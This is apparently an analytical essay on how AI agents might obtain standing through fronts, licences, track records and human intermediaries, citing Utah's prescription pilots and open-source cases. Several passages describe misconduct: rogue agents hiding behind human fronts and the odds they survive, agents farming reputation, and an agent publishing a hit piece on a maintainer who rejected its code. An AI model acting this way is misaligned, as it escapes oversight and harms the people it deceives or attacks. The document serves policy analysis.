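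The freezing procedures look the most useful of these measures because they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Training would stop a well-behaved agent from drifting into unregulated finance, but a rogue agent is one whose training has already failed in some way, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Under the identifier scheme, as under AULA, sellers could choose not to check.

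### How far a front gets an AI system

An AI agent that works openly for a company does not need a front. The evidence contradicts the sceptics' claim that an agent without a principal cannot obtain standing. Providers have offered companies to customers they never identified, and hundreds of employers have hired people who gave false names. But a front still needs human helpers. Police can find them, prosecutors can offer them lighter sentences in return for testimony, and they may change sides on their own.

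Time therefore matters more than intelligence here. If a front needs six helpers, and each independently has a 10% chance per year of exposing it (an invented rate), the front has an 85% chance of lasting three months, a 53% chance of lasting a year and a 15% chance of lasting three years. The New Jersey scheme had six helpers and lasted about three years, so the real risk may be lower, at least for a front with a state behind it.

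Fronts are thus a much better answer to the sceptics for quick actions than for slow ones. If AI systems compressed years of research into months, investigators who needed three years to expose a front would do so long after it had served its purpose. A front might well last long enough to pay for a month of rented computing, but it would be a poor way to hold a ten-year lease on a data centre, because the landlord, the bank and every helper would have ten years to notice something wrong.

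## Licences and regulated occupations

Anyone with a name and a bank account can buy flour, but the law reserves some work, such as prescribing medicine, for people whom the state has examined and approved. An AI agent may be unable to rely on its principal's standing for this work, because the principal may not be approved either. A company, for example, is not a doctor, so it has to hire one or persuade the state to change the rule.

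### What a licence requires

In the United States, states issue most occupational licences. Doctors apply to a state medical board, and lawyers usually apply to the state's highest court. A new doctor needs a medical degree, a pass in a three-part national exam and at least a year of supervised hospital training. A new lawyer normally needs a law degree, a pass in the bar exam and a favourable character report, which covers matters such as past convictions. Insurance rules vary more. English law firms must carry insurance against claims for their mistakes, while most American states let lawyers practise without it.

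Practising without a licence is usually a crime. Unlicensed medical practice is a felony in New York, and in California someone who practises law without a licence can go to jail for up to a year. Licence holders who help others break these rules risk losing their own licences.

AI systems have been able to pass the written exams since 2023, but the other requirements assume a human applicant. The law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed human issues each prescription.

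In 2025, 21.6% of American workers had a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations, but only 6.4% in computing and mathematics. Some of these workers did not need the licence for their current job. According to the LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows*, 84.4% of workers needed their credential for their job in 2018, a figure that apparently counts only workers who had a licence or a certificate. If the same proportion applies to licences today, about 18% of all workers need one for their job.

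### Legal advice from software

American states define the practice of law differently. All of them include arguing someone else's case in court, and most include applying the law to a particular person's facts, such as telling a tenant whether she can break her lease. Publishing general legal information is normally lawful. People may also represent themselves, so the tenant can ask a chatbot what to write and sign and file the document herself. The document counts because she signed it, whether or not the chatbot's developer broke the law by advising her.

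In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in the state, ruling that the company selling it was practising law without a licence. The program drafted wills and leases from a user's answers. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

The best-known American case about an AI lawyer concerned deceptive marketing, not licensing. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving customers because it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the results. In January 2025, the commissioners approved a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between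 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order lets the company compare its service to a real lawyer if it has enough evidence, so a better product would satisfy the FTC, though not a state that reserves legal advice for humans.

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give. Notifying users that the chatbot is not human would not be a defence. Users could still act on the advice under such a law.

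In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses an AI system to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it. The firm carries insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. Its co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator, said that he would check every document at first and later only a sample. The licence belongs to the firm and its solicitors, so the AI system works on borrowed standing, like the bakery's purchasing agent.

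### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has let a company plan for prescriptions that no doctor reads beforehand. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

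Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, but Utah did not license the system itself. The promise covers a doctor who has no contact with the patient and whose only role is to be the "named prescriber", so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it. Patients keep their right to sue, and either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time.

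A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database.
3. The AI system asks whether the drug is working and checks for side effects, interactions, allergies, new illnesses and missing laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

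Human review of prescription renewals in Doctronic's Utah pilot declines in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards, and after that they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be far weaker than the contract requires.

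The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. Agreement rises to 97% if cases in which a second doctor was satisfied are included. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, as TechTarget also reports in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with each other.

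These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The absence of incidents is weak evidence at this scale. If 250 patients all avoid serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the standard rule that the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 patients without an incident, the limit would be about 0.24%.

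Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board therefore could not stop the pilot, even though it normally judges whether someone is fit to practise medicine in Utah.

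As of July 2026, federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah cannot waive federal law. Its pilot therefore depends partly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not intervening. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, which he introduced in January 2025 after an earlier version in 2023, would remove the federal obstacle by allowing an AI system to count as a prescriber if its state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

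### Expansion and prohibition

Utah had four such pilots by October 2026, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, but must pass a patient to a human at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. Nolla Health's system may issue first prescriptions for acne. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a doctor reviews every case after the system has prescribed. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Nolla's system could therefore be prescribing with only sampled review after about three months, while a human doctor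 trains for years.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Whether it reaches 95% could depend heavily on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would pass if a second doctor's agreement could count when the first disagreed.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even if they sign off on them. A 2025 Nevada law forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Since January 2026 California has banned AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed human is providing the care, but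 this rule does not forbid the service itself, as the Illinois law does.

These laws leave a large gap, because someone can still discuss a panic attack with a general-purpose chatbot that does not claim to be a therapist.

### Driverless cars

Companies have obtained permission for machines to drive without a licensed human approving each trip. California requires permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. A company must also show that it can cover $5 million in damages. The table gives the main dates for Waymo, which began as a Google project, and for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

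| Permission in California | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a human at the wheel | September 2014 | 2015 |
| Test with nobody at the wheel | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Charge for driverless rides | August 2023 | June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco |
| Charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours | August 2023 | August 2023 |

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension came 75 days after the August approval, whereas Waymo had taken almost nine years to get from its first test permit to full commercial permission. General Motors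 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Regulators did not cause all of Waymo's nine-year wait, since the technology was not ready for much of that time. Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By this rough comparison, California's process may have added up to about three years, but probably less, because San Francisco is harder to drive in.

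Cruise's driverless permits covered its whole fleet, so when California suspended them after one car dragged a pedestrian, every driverless Cruise car had to leave the state's roads, including cars that had never hit anyone. A human driver might have lost only their own licence for the same act. Suspending the whole fleet makes sense when all the cars run the same software, but it also means that a company can spend years gaining permission for thousands of copies and lose it for all of them at once.

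### A licensed human who signs

In most regulated work, the simplest solution is for an AI system to prepare the document and a licensed human to sign it. The law already allows professionals to use assistants. A lawyer may sign a trainee's draft if she takes responsibility for it. She needs no new permission to do the same with an AI system's draft, so this route involves almost no delay.

A licensed professional's signature is only as reliable as the review behind it. The reviewer needs the underlying facts, enough time to consider them and the freedom to refuse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that licensed doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay routine claims faster, but 1.2 seconds is too short to review a patient's circumstances.

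One practical test of whether reviewers are checking an AI system's work is how often they disagree with it. Doctronic's doctors asked for more information in 9% of the cases where the AI system recommended renewal, which suggests that they were reading the files. A better test would be to add some files with known errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. If an AI system is almost always right, its reviewers may go days without finding a mistake and stop looking carefully.

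A doctor has time to properly review only so many requests. Suppose a doctor spends seven hours a day on reviews, and checking a recommended renewal takes three minutes while an escalated case takes twelve. These times are invented, but the shares of recommended renewals (72%) and escalated cases (28%) come from Utah. The average request then takes (0.72 × 3) + (0.28 × 12), or about 5.5 minutes, so the doctor can review 76 requests a day.

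| How doctors handle the requests | Requests per doctor per day | Doctors needed for 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Check every file properly | 76 | 132 |
| Check every escalation and 10% of recommended renewals | 117 | 86 |
| The same, after the company removes the overly cautious escalations | 164 | 61 |
| Spend ten seconds on every file | 2,520 | 4 |

Moving from full review to a 10% sample reduces the number of doctors needed by only about a third, because escalated cases take most of their time. A company that wants to grow has a strong reason to reduce escalations. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This is reasonable if the extra approvals are safe, but it could also remove escalations that patients need.

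Replacing review with a ten-second glance is tempting because it cuts the number of doctors needed from 132 to 4, as the last row shows, and every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name. Proper review is still feasible in some markets. Doctronic's proposal to Utah mentions a network of more than 100 doctors in the state. If 100 of them worked on renewals full time, they could properly check about 7,600 a day.

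The person who signs is normally liable for careless work. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, even though the lawyers had not known the cases were false. Liability gives reviewers a reason to read before signing. It also makes them convenient to blame, especially if an employer sets a quota that leaves no time to read.

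Responsibility is less clear when the doctor's only role is to be named on the prescription. Utah's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Mello considers Doctronic's accountability unclear when an error injures someone. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she explains that courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it before them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. Such a policy could compensate a patient, and an insurer that expected large claims might require more review than the state does.

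An AI agent without a principal would find it harder to recruit a doctor than the kind of helper North Korea's IT workers used, because a doctor has a valuable licence to lose and anyone can look up a licence number. But a doctor who signs files carelessly may not notice or ask who is preparing them.

### Whom licensing protects

Supporters of licensing point out that patients and clients cannot easily judge the work they are buying. Someone whose blood pressure drug is slowly harming her kidneys may feel well for months. The American College of Physicians argues that a doctor may discover a worsening condition when a patient asks to renew a prescription. The state can also stop a dangerous practitioner by revoking a licence, without waiting for each victim to sue. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that designs like Utah's make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

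Critics reply that licensing also protects existing licence holders from competition. A 2015 report by the Obama White House found that the share of American workers needing a licence had grown about fivefold since the 1950s, and cited studies in which licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that such a board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

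Both arguments apply to Utah. Only doctors and physician assistants signed the medical board's letter, so the signatories knew the risks of a bad renewal and also belonged to the professions whose work was at stake. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the fair comparison for Doctronic is a hurried doctor or a lapsed prescription, not the careful reassessment that the board describes. However, after three months the state's AI office had favourable anecdotes but no robust evidence that patients were better off.

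Legislators have previously changed the rules on who or what may do this work. Utah had already extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others, and Texas took only months to exempt legal software. Utah's officials are now considering about 40 more proposals for healthcare pilots. One of their long-term ideas is a form of physician licence for AI, with FDA-evaluated training, a state-supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), while Delaware has barred nonhuman entities from holding a doctor's or nurse's licence. An AI system may therefore be able to prescribe in some states but not others, and one state's permission would not normally let it treat patients in another.

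## How long trust takes to build

A licence lets strangers rely on an official's check of someone's competence. Most work requires no licence, so customers, lenders and colleagues decide for themselves whom to trust, usually based on past behaviour. A new AI agent has no record under its own name. Software can do many jobs at once, so the lack of a record will slow an agent down less if trust takes a certain number of successful jobs than if it takes years.

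### Why newcomers get worse terms

People with a bad reputation online can often get rid of it by registering again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2001) calculates how much this harms everyone else. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Players can see the history of each other's current names, but they can change names without penalty, and a cheat with a new name looks the same as a real newcomer.

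The main result follows from comparing what a player gains and loses by cheating. Let *g* be the gain from cheating once, here 2 − 1 = 1 point, and let *D* be the total a player loses by being a newcomer instead of a veteran. A veteran who cheats and then re-registers gains *g* and loses *D*, so cheating is unprofitable only if *D* ≥ *g*. If newcomers got the same terms as veterans, *D* would be zero and everyone could profit by cheating and re-registering after every round.

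Newcomers' loss has to be slightly larger than this because some cheats leave before they suffer it. If a fraction α of players leaves after each round, the condition becomes *D* ≥ *g*/(1 − α). With one player in ten leaving, newcomers must be at least 1.11 points worse off. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick analyse, newcomers lose these points by cooperating with veterans who sometimes cheat them. In a large population, veterans would have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the average score would be about 0.95 instead of 1.

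Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. One alternative is to welcome newcomers and have everyone stop cooperating if anybody cheats, but then a single mistyped key could end cooperation across the community. In real markets, the distrust is milder. Early eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and people trading Magic cards expected the newcomer to send a card first.

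In the model, newcomers must give something up, though not necessarily by waiting. A waiting period deters cheats only if they lose something by waiting. A human trader who must wait six months for full privileges loses six months of business. Someone running a thousand AI agents could let a thousand new accounts age at once while the agents did other work. The age of an account is therefore weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a person.

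Copying can also increase the gain from cheating. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent under one good name, and each copy could cheat a supplier out of $500 on the same afternoon. Fear of losing that name would restrain the company only if the name were worth more than $500,000. If each copy had its own name, suppliers could treat each one as a newcomer, which would remove much of the advantage of having copies.

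Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying, but cryptography prevents it from learning which pseudonym the applicant receives. Members can then treat newcomers well, because nobody can come back under a second such pseudonym. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to limit each principal, rather than each agent, to one pseudonym, since an agent can be copied a thousand times overnight. Blycha and colleagues' registry, which links every agent to a legal person, would make this possible.

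### The arithmetic of a track record

Honest agents also make mistakes, and a customer will want to know how often. Suppose she has no idea at first and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* successes in a row, she should put the chance that the next job succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 50% with no record, 90% after 8 successes and 99% after 98.

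Smaller failure rates take longer to rule out. By the same rule of three as in Utah's prescription pilot, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is just under 5%. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700.

This takes roughly *n*/(*cr*) + *L* days, where *c* is the number of copies at work, *r* is the number of jobs each copy does per day, and *L* is the number of days before anyone can tell whether a job succeeded. The table uses invented rates of work.

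| Work | 3,000 jobs by one agent | 3,000 jobs by 1,000 copies | Wait to learn the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments, 3,000 a day | 1 day | 1.5 minutes | Hours, or months if the payer can dispute the charge |
| Flour orders, one every three days | 25 years | 9 days | A few days |
| Five-year business loans, ten a day | 10 months | 7 hours | Up to five years |
| Bridge designs, one a month | 250 years | 3 months | Decades |

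Running many copies of an AI system speeds up the work, but building a track record also requires waiting for results, which can take years however capable the system is. A thousand copies could design 3,000 bridges in three months, but somebody would still have to build them, and a design that cracks after thirty years of traffic would seem sound until then.

Customers do not always need a long track record. Engineers check one another's calculations and test materials, so a client can trust a bridge without waiting to see whether 3,000 similar ones stay standing. If a program can verify a mathematical proof, the prover's reputation hardly matters. An AI system could therefore get a bridge built much sooner if a trusted engineer could check its design and was willing to sign it.

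A new version of an AI system may behave differently from the one that earned the track record. A company that replaces its model every six months will never have ten years of evidence about any one model. Its customers will have to judge how much of the old record applies to the new model.

Success in small jobs is also poor evidence about large ones. The jobs may require different skills, since an agent that pays office bills correctly might still misread the terms of a $10 million acquisition. The agent or its operator may also be behaving well only until cheating becomes worthwhile. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 79 are reliable, 20 are careless, and one is a cheat who will do every small job perfectly. A long trial eliminates the careless ones and leaves 80, including the cheat, so the chance that a given newcomer is a cheat rises from 1% before the trial to 1.25% for those who pass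 it.

### What strangers will accept

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a controlled experiment that measured how much a newcomer loses in an ordinary market. An established dealer in vintage postcards prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name, which had favourable ratings from more than 2,000 people, and the other under one of seven new names. The goods, packaging and service were equally good, so the main difference was the reputation buyers could see.

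Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name, although the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 19%. The established name sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names. In a smaller test, one or two complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

A seller with no record could begin trading immediately by accepting a somewhat lower price. But the minimum bids averaged only $13, so buyers had little to lose. The discount also seems low by Friedman and Resnick's standard. A seller who kept the buyer's money and sent nothing would gain the full price, which is about as much as an 8.1% discount would cost the seller over 12 sales. If newcomers could sell at the normal price after fewer than about 12 sales, the discount alone would not deter cheating.

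Lenders are more likely to require a minimum length of credit history. A standard FICO score, the best-known US credit score, requires at least one account that has been open for six months and some activity in the past six months. Paying faster does not shorten the wait. VantageScore, a rival, can score people with about a month of history, which suggests that the six-month minimum is partly FICO's choice. Both scores are for human consumers, so an AI agent that borrows for a company would rely on the credit of the company or its owner.

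A company's age also helps predict how long it will last. US government figures show that roughly one new business in five closes within a year, half within five years and about two-thirds within ten. A business that has already lasted five years therefore has about a two-thirds chance of lasting five more, compared with about 50% for a new one. A landlord offering a ten-year lease has good reason to prefer the older business, even if an excellent AI system runs the new one.

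### Contributors to open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject. Contributors build their records in public, and someone with a long enough record may gain the power to change the code directly.

An attacker sought this power over xz Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, had direct access to the code by December 2022 and released a version of the library in March 2023. In February 2024, after 28 months of earning trust, the same account added a hidden back door, which a developer named Andres Freund discovered and reported about five weeks later, in March.

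Jia Tan's useful patches were evidence of competence but poor evidence of intentions, because honest contributors and patient attackers both write useful patches. The possible gain, access to computers running the software, was worth far more than the work required of a newcomer. The time this work took probably limited the number of attacks, because a human team can spend two years on only a few projects. AI agents could contribute to hundreds of projects at once, so the time required would deter their operators less.

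AI agents have begun to build track records quickly. An agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on February 1, 2026, and within two weeks had submitted 103 pull requests to 95 projects, several of which maintainers accepted, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Jia Tan's first accepted patch had taken more than three months. The agent told a maintainer, Nolan Lawson, that it was an autonomous AI system and cited its accepted work as a reference. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that such "reputation farming" could be used to prepare attacks, as CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports. The reports give no indication that Kai Gritun's contributions were malicious, and having a few changes accepted is still far from having direct access.

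*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 1,262 attempts by six AI coding agents to make software faster. It suggests that an agent's record with a particular project matters.

| The project's history with the agent | Share of its fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| Never seen the agent | 37% |
| Seen it, but accepted nothing | 31% |
| Accepted 1 to 4 earlier contributions | 51% |
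| Accepted 5 to 19 | 58% |
| Accepted 20 or more | 70% |

Earned trust probably explains only part of this pattern. Some projects welcome AI agents in general and others do not, and with certain agents the person who submitted the work usually also approved it. A long list of accepted contributions may also make an agent look more reliable than it is. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 accepted fixes, only 18 did what the agent had claimed, and 14 changed the software's behaviour in ways that its tests did not cover.

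Human contributors benefit from familiarity too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 89.7% of pull requests written without AI from the half of contributors who had written most of a project's code, compared with 78.4% from people who had written none of it.

Maintainers have received so many submissions that they now place a larger burden on newcomers. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* announced that projects could accept pull requests only from existing collaborators, or accept none. In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider could have open at once, with exemptions for people maintainers trust.

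An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap, so running more copies under one account does not raise the limit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* also describes plans to exempt contributors automatically based on an earlier accepted pull request, the age of their account or membership of an organisation. Membership looks the most useful of these signals because other people have to grant it, while anyone can get an older account by waiting.

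Caps on submissions reduce their volume but do little to stop patient attackers. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in the xz and Shai-Hulud worm attacks came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. He thinks projects most need more reviewers and better control over who can do what.

Some projects ban AI-generated contributions regardless of the contributor's record. By November 11, 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 of them, including the browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox OS. These bans stop agents that disclose that they are AI. Other projects have less strict rules. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), the Transformers project does not allow generative AI in a first contribution, and typescript-eslint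 allows it but requires a human to write the description. Under the Transformers rule, a human has to earn the project's initial trust.

Maintainers may also want a relationship with contributors, which a good record cannot replace. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at EuroPython that kept returning to the loss of human connection. For a volunteer, helping a beginner may be worthwhile because the beginner could become a colleague, even if an AI agent would have written better code that day.

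### When people know it is an AI system

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small performance improvement from an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent had chosen a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark work suited to newcomers. Mossdorf's *WTF* reports that Shambaugh referred to the agent's own website when explaining the rejection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

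The agent's operator later came forward but remained anonymous, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator could therefore abandon the agent's name and start again with almost nothing to lose, which is the situation Friedman and Resnick's model describes.

In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment on how customers react when they learn that they are dealing with AI. A Chinese financial company offered loan renewals by telephone to more than 6,000 customers. A chatbot that did not say it was a chatbot sold as well as skilled staff and about four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it told customers at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

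In another 2019 experiment, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as in Friedman and Resnick's model, against either a human or a program. The program was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when they believed it was human. People who knew they were playing a program remained biased against it even after it had cooperated with them repeatedly.

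Both experiments took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, so attitudes may have changed. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann still found a penalty in 13 experiments published in 2025, at least for people who use AI in their work. Disclosing that use consistently reduced trust. Students, for instance, trusted a teacher about 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when users disclosed it themselves.

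These results give people who deploy AI agents a reason to hide them and a reason to fear discovery. The penalty for disclosing them will matter less when customers can check the product or get their money back, and more in work such as therapy or negotiation, where people care who they are dealing with.

### Paying to skip the wait

A newcomer can often use money or someone else's reputation in place of a track record. Suppose a new company run by an AI agent wants a supplier to deliver $100,000 of equipment and wait 60 days for payment. The prices below are rough estimates.

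| Way to reassure the supplier | How soon | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a $100,000 deposit | A day or two | $1,300, if money costs 8% a year |
| Buy a payment guarantee from an insurer | Days or weeks | $1,000 to $3,000, if the insurer agrees |
| Have a parent company promise to pay | Days | Nothing at first, but the parent risks $100,000 |
| Buy an established company | Months | $300,000 to $450,000 for one that earns its owner $150,000 a year |
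| Operate under a known brand | Weeks or months | An initial fee, then perhaps 5% of sales |

A deposit is the only one of these that doesn't require anyone to think well of the newcomer. It must be at least as large as the possible gain from cheating, so it works better for a delivery of equipment than for access to a bank's computers. Someone also has to hold the money and decide whether the newcomer has broken the agreement. Friedman and Resnick consider a simple entry fee easier for this reason, although a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude honest people with little money.

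An insurer can cover an AI agent that lacks a track record by charging more. After 100 trials without a failure, the insurer can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so to be safe it might charge $3,000 to cover a possible loss of $100,000, before its own costs. After 3,000 such trials, it might charge $100 by the same reasoning. An AI agent could therefore start work long before it had a good record, if the work was profitable enough to pay the early premiums. The insurer would still face the risk of a fault that made every copy fail in the same week.

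A guarantor is the easiest solution for an agent whose principal already has a good reputation. The water-testing laboratory could order equipment on its parent company's credit the day it opened. An agent without a principal would have to find someone willing to risk $100,000 on a stranger.

Buying a company gives the new owner its name, contracts and history, but not necessarily its customers' loyalty. A bank may ask who the new owner is, and experienced staff may leave. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled owners can sell their names to less skilled ones. Names still carry some information in that model, but less than if nobody could sell them.

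Using an established brand is faster than building a new one. Resnick and colleagues give the examples of Dell and L.L. Bean, which brought their existing reputations to the internet. Brand owners usually want control over anyone who borrows their name, because one careless user can damage it for everyone. A well-known company that let 10,000 AI agents trade under its name would need some way to inspect their work, and could withdraw the name from all of them after a single scandal.

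## Directing people at a distance

An AI agent with money and a good reputation still cannot carry a box upstairs, but it can hire someone who can. An intermediary is a human who carries out tasks on instructions from an AI agent or any other distant director. Finding an intermediary may take only minutes, but employers have long had difficulty getting intermediaries to do what they wanted.

### Effort, knowledge and choice

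Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal wants an agent to do something, but their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Here the "agent" is a human and the AI system is on the principal's side, so "worker" and "employer" are less confusing terms.

Suppose an AI agent offers $40 to anyone who will collect a parcel from a post office across town. The agent cannot see whether the worker waited in the queue or gave up after five minutes, a problem economists call hidden effort. The worker may also know something useful, such as that this post office returns unclaimed parcels on Fridays, but have no particular reason to mention it. The agent also has to choose a worker beforehand from applicants who all describe themselves as reliable, and a low fee can make that harder because the most reliable people may have better offers.

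Pay and checking solve part of the problem. Let *c* be the amount of money that would just make up for the worker's time and trouble, *L* what the worker loses if the employer catches them shirking, and *p* the chance of being caught. A worker who cares only about money does the job if *p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

In the parcel case, the worker can lose only the $40 fee. If the trip costs $20 in effort, a worker who makes it is $20 better off. A worker who stays home and claims to have gone keeps the $40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. Staying home is therefore the better choice unless *p* is at least 50%. The table varies one detail of this case at a time.

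| Change to the parcel job | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The fee is $100 | 20% |
| The worker would also lose $60 of future work | 20% |
| Only 80% of people who do the job get paid | 70% |
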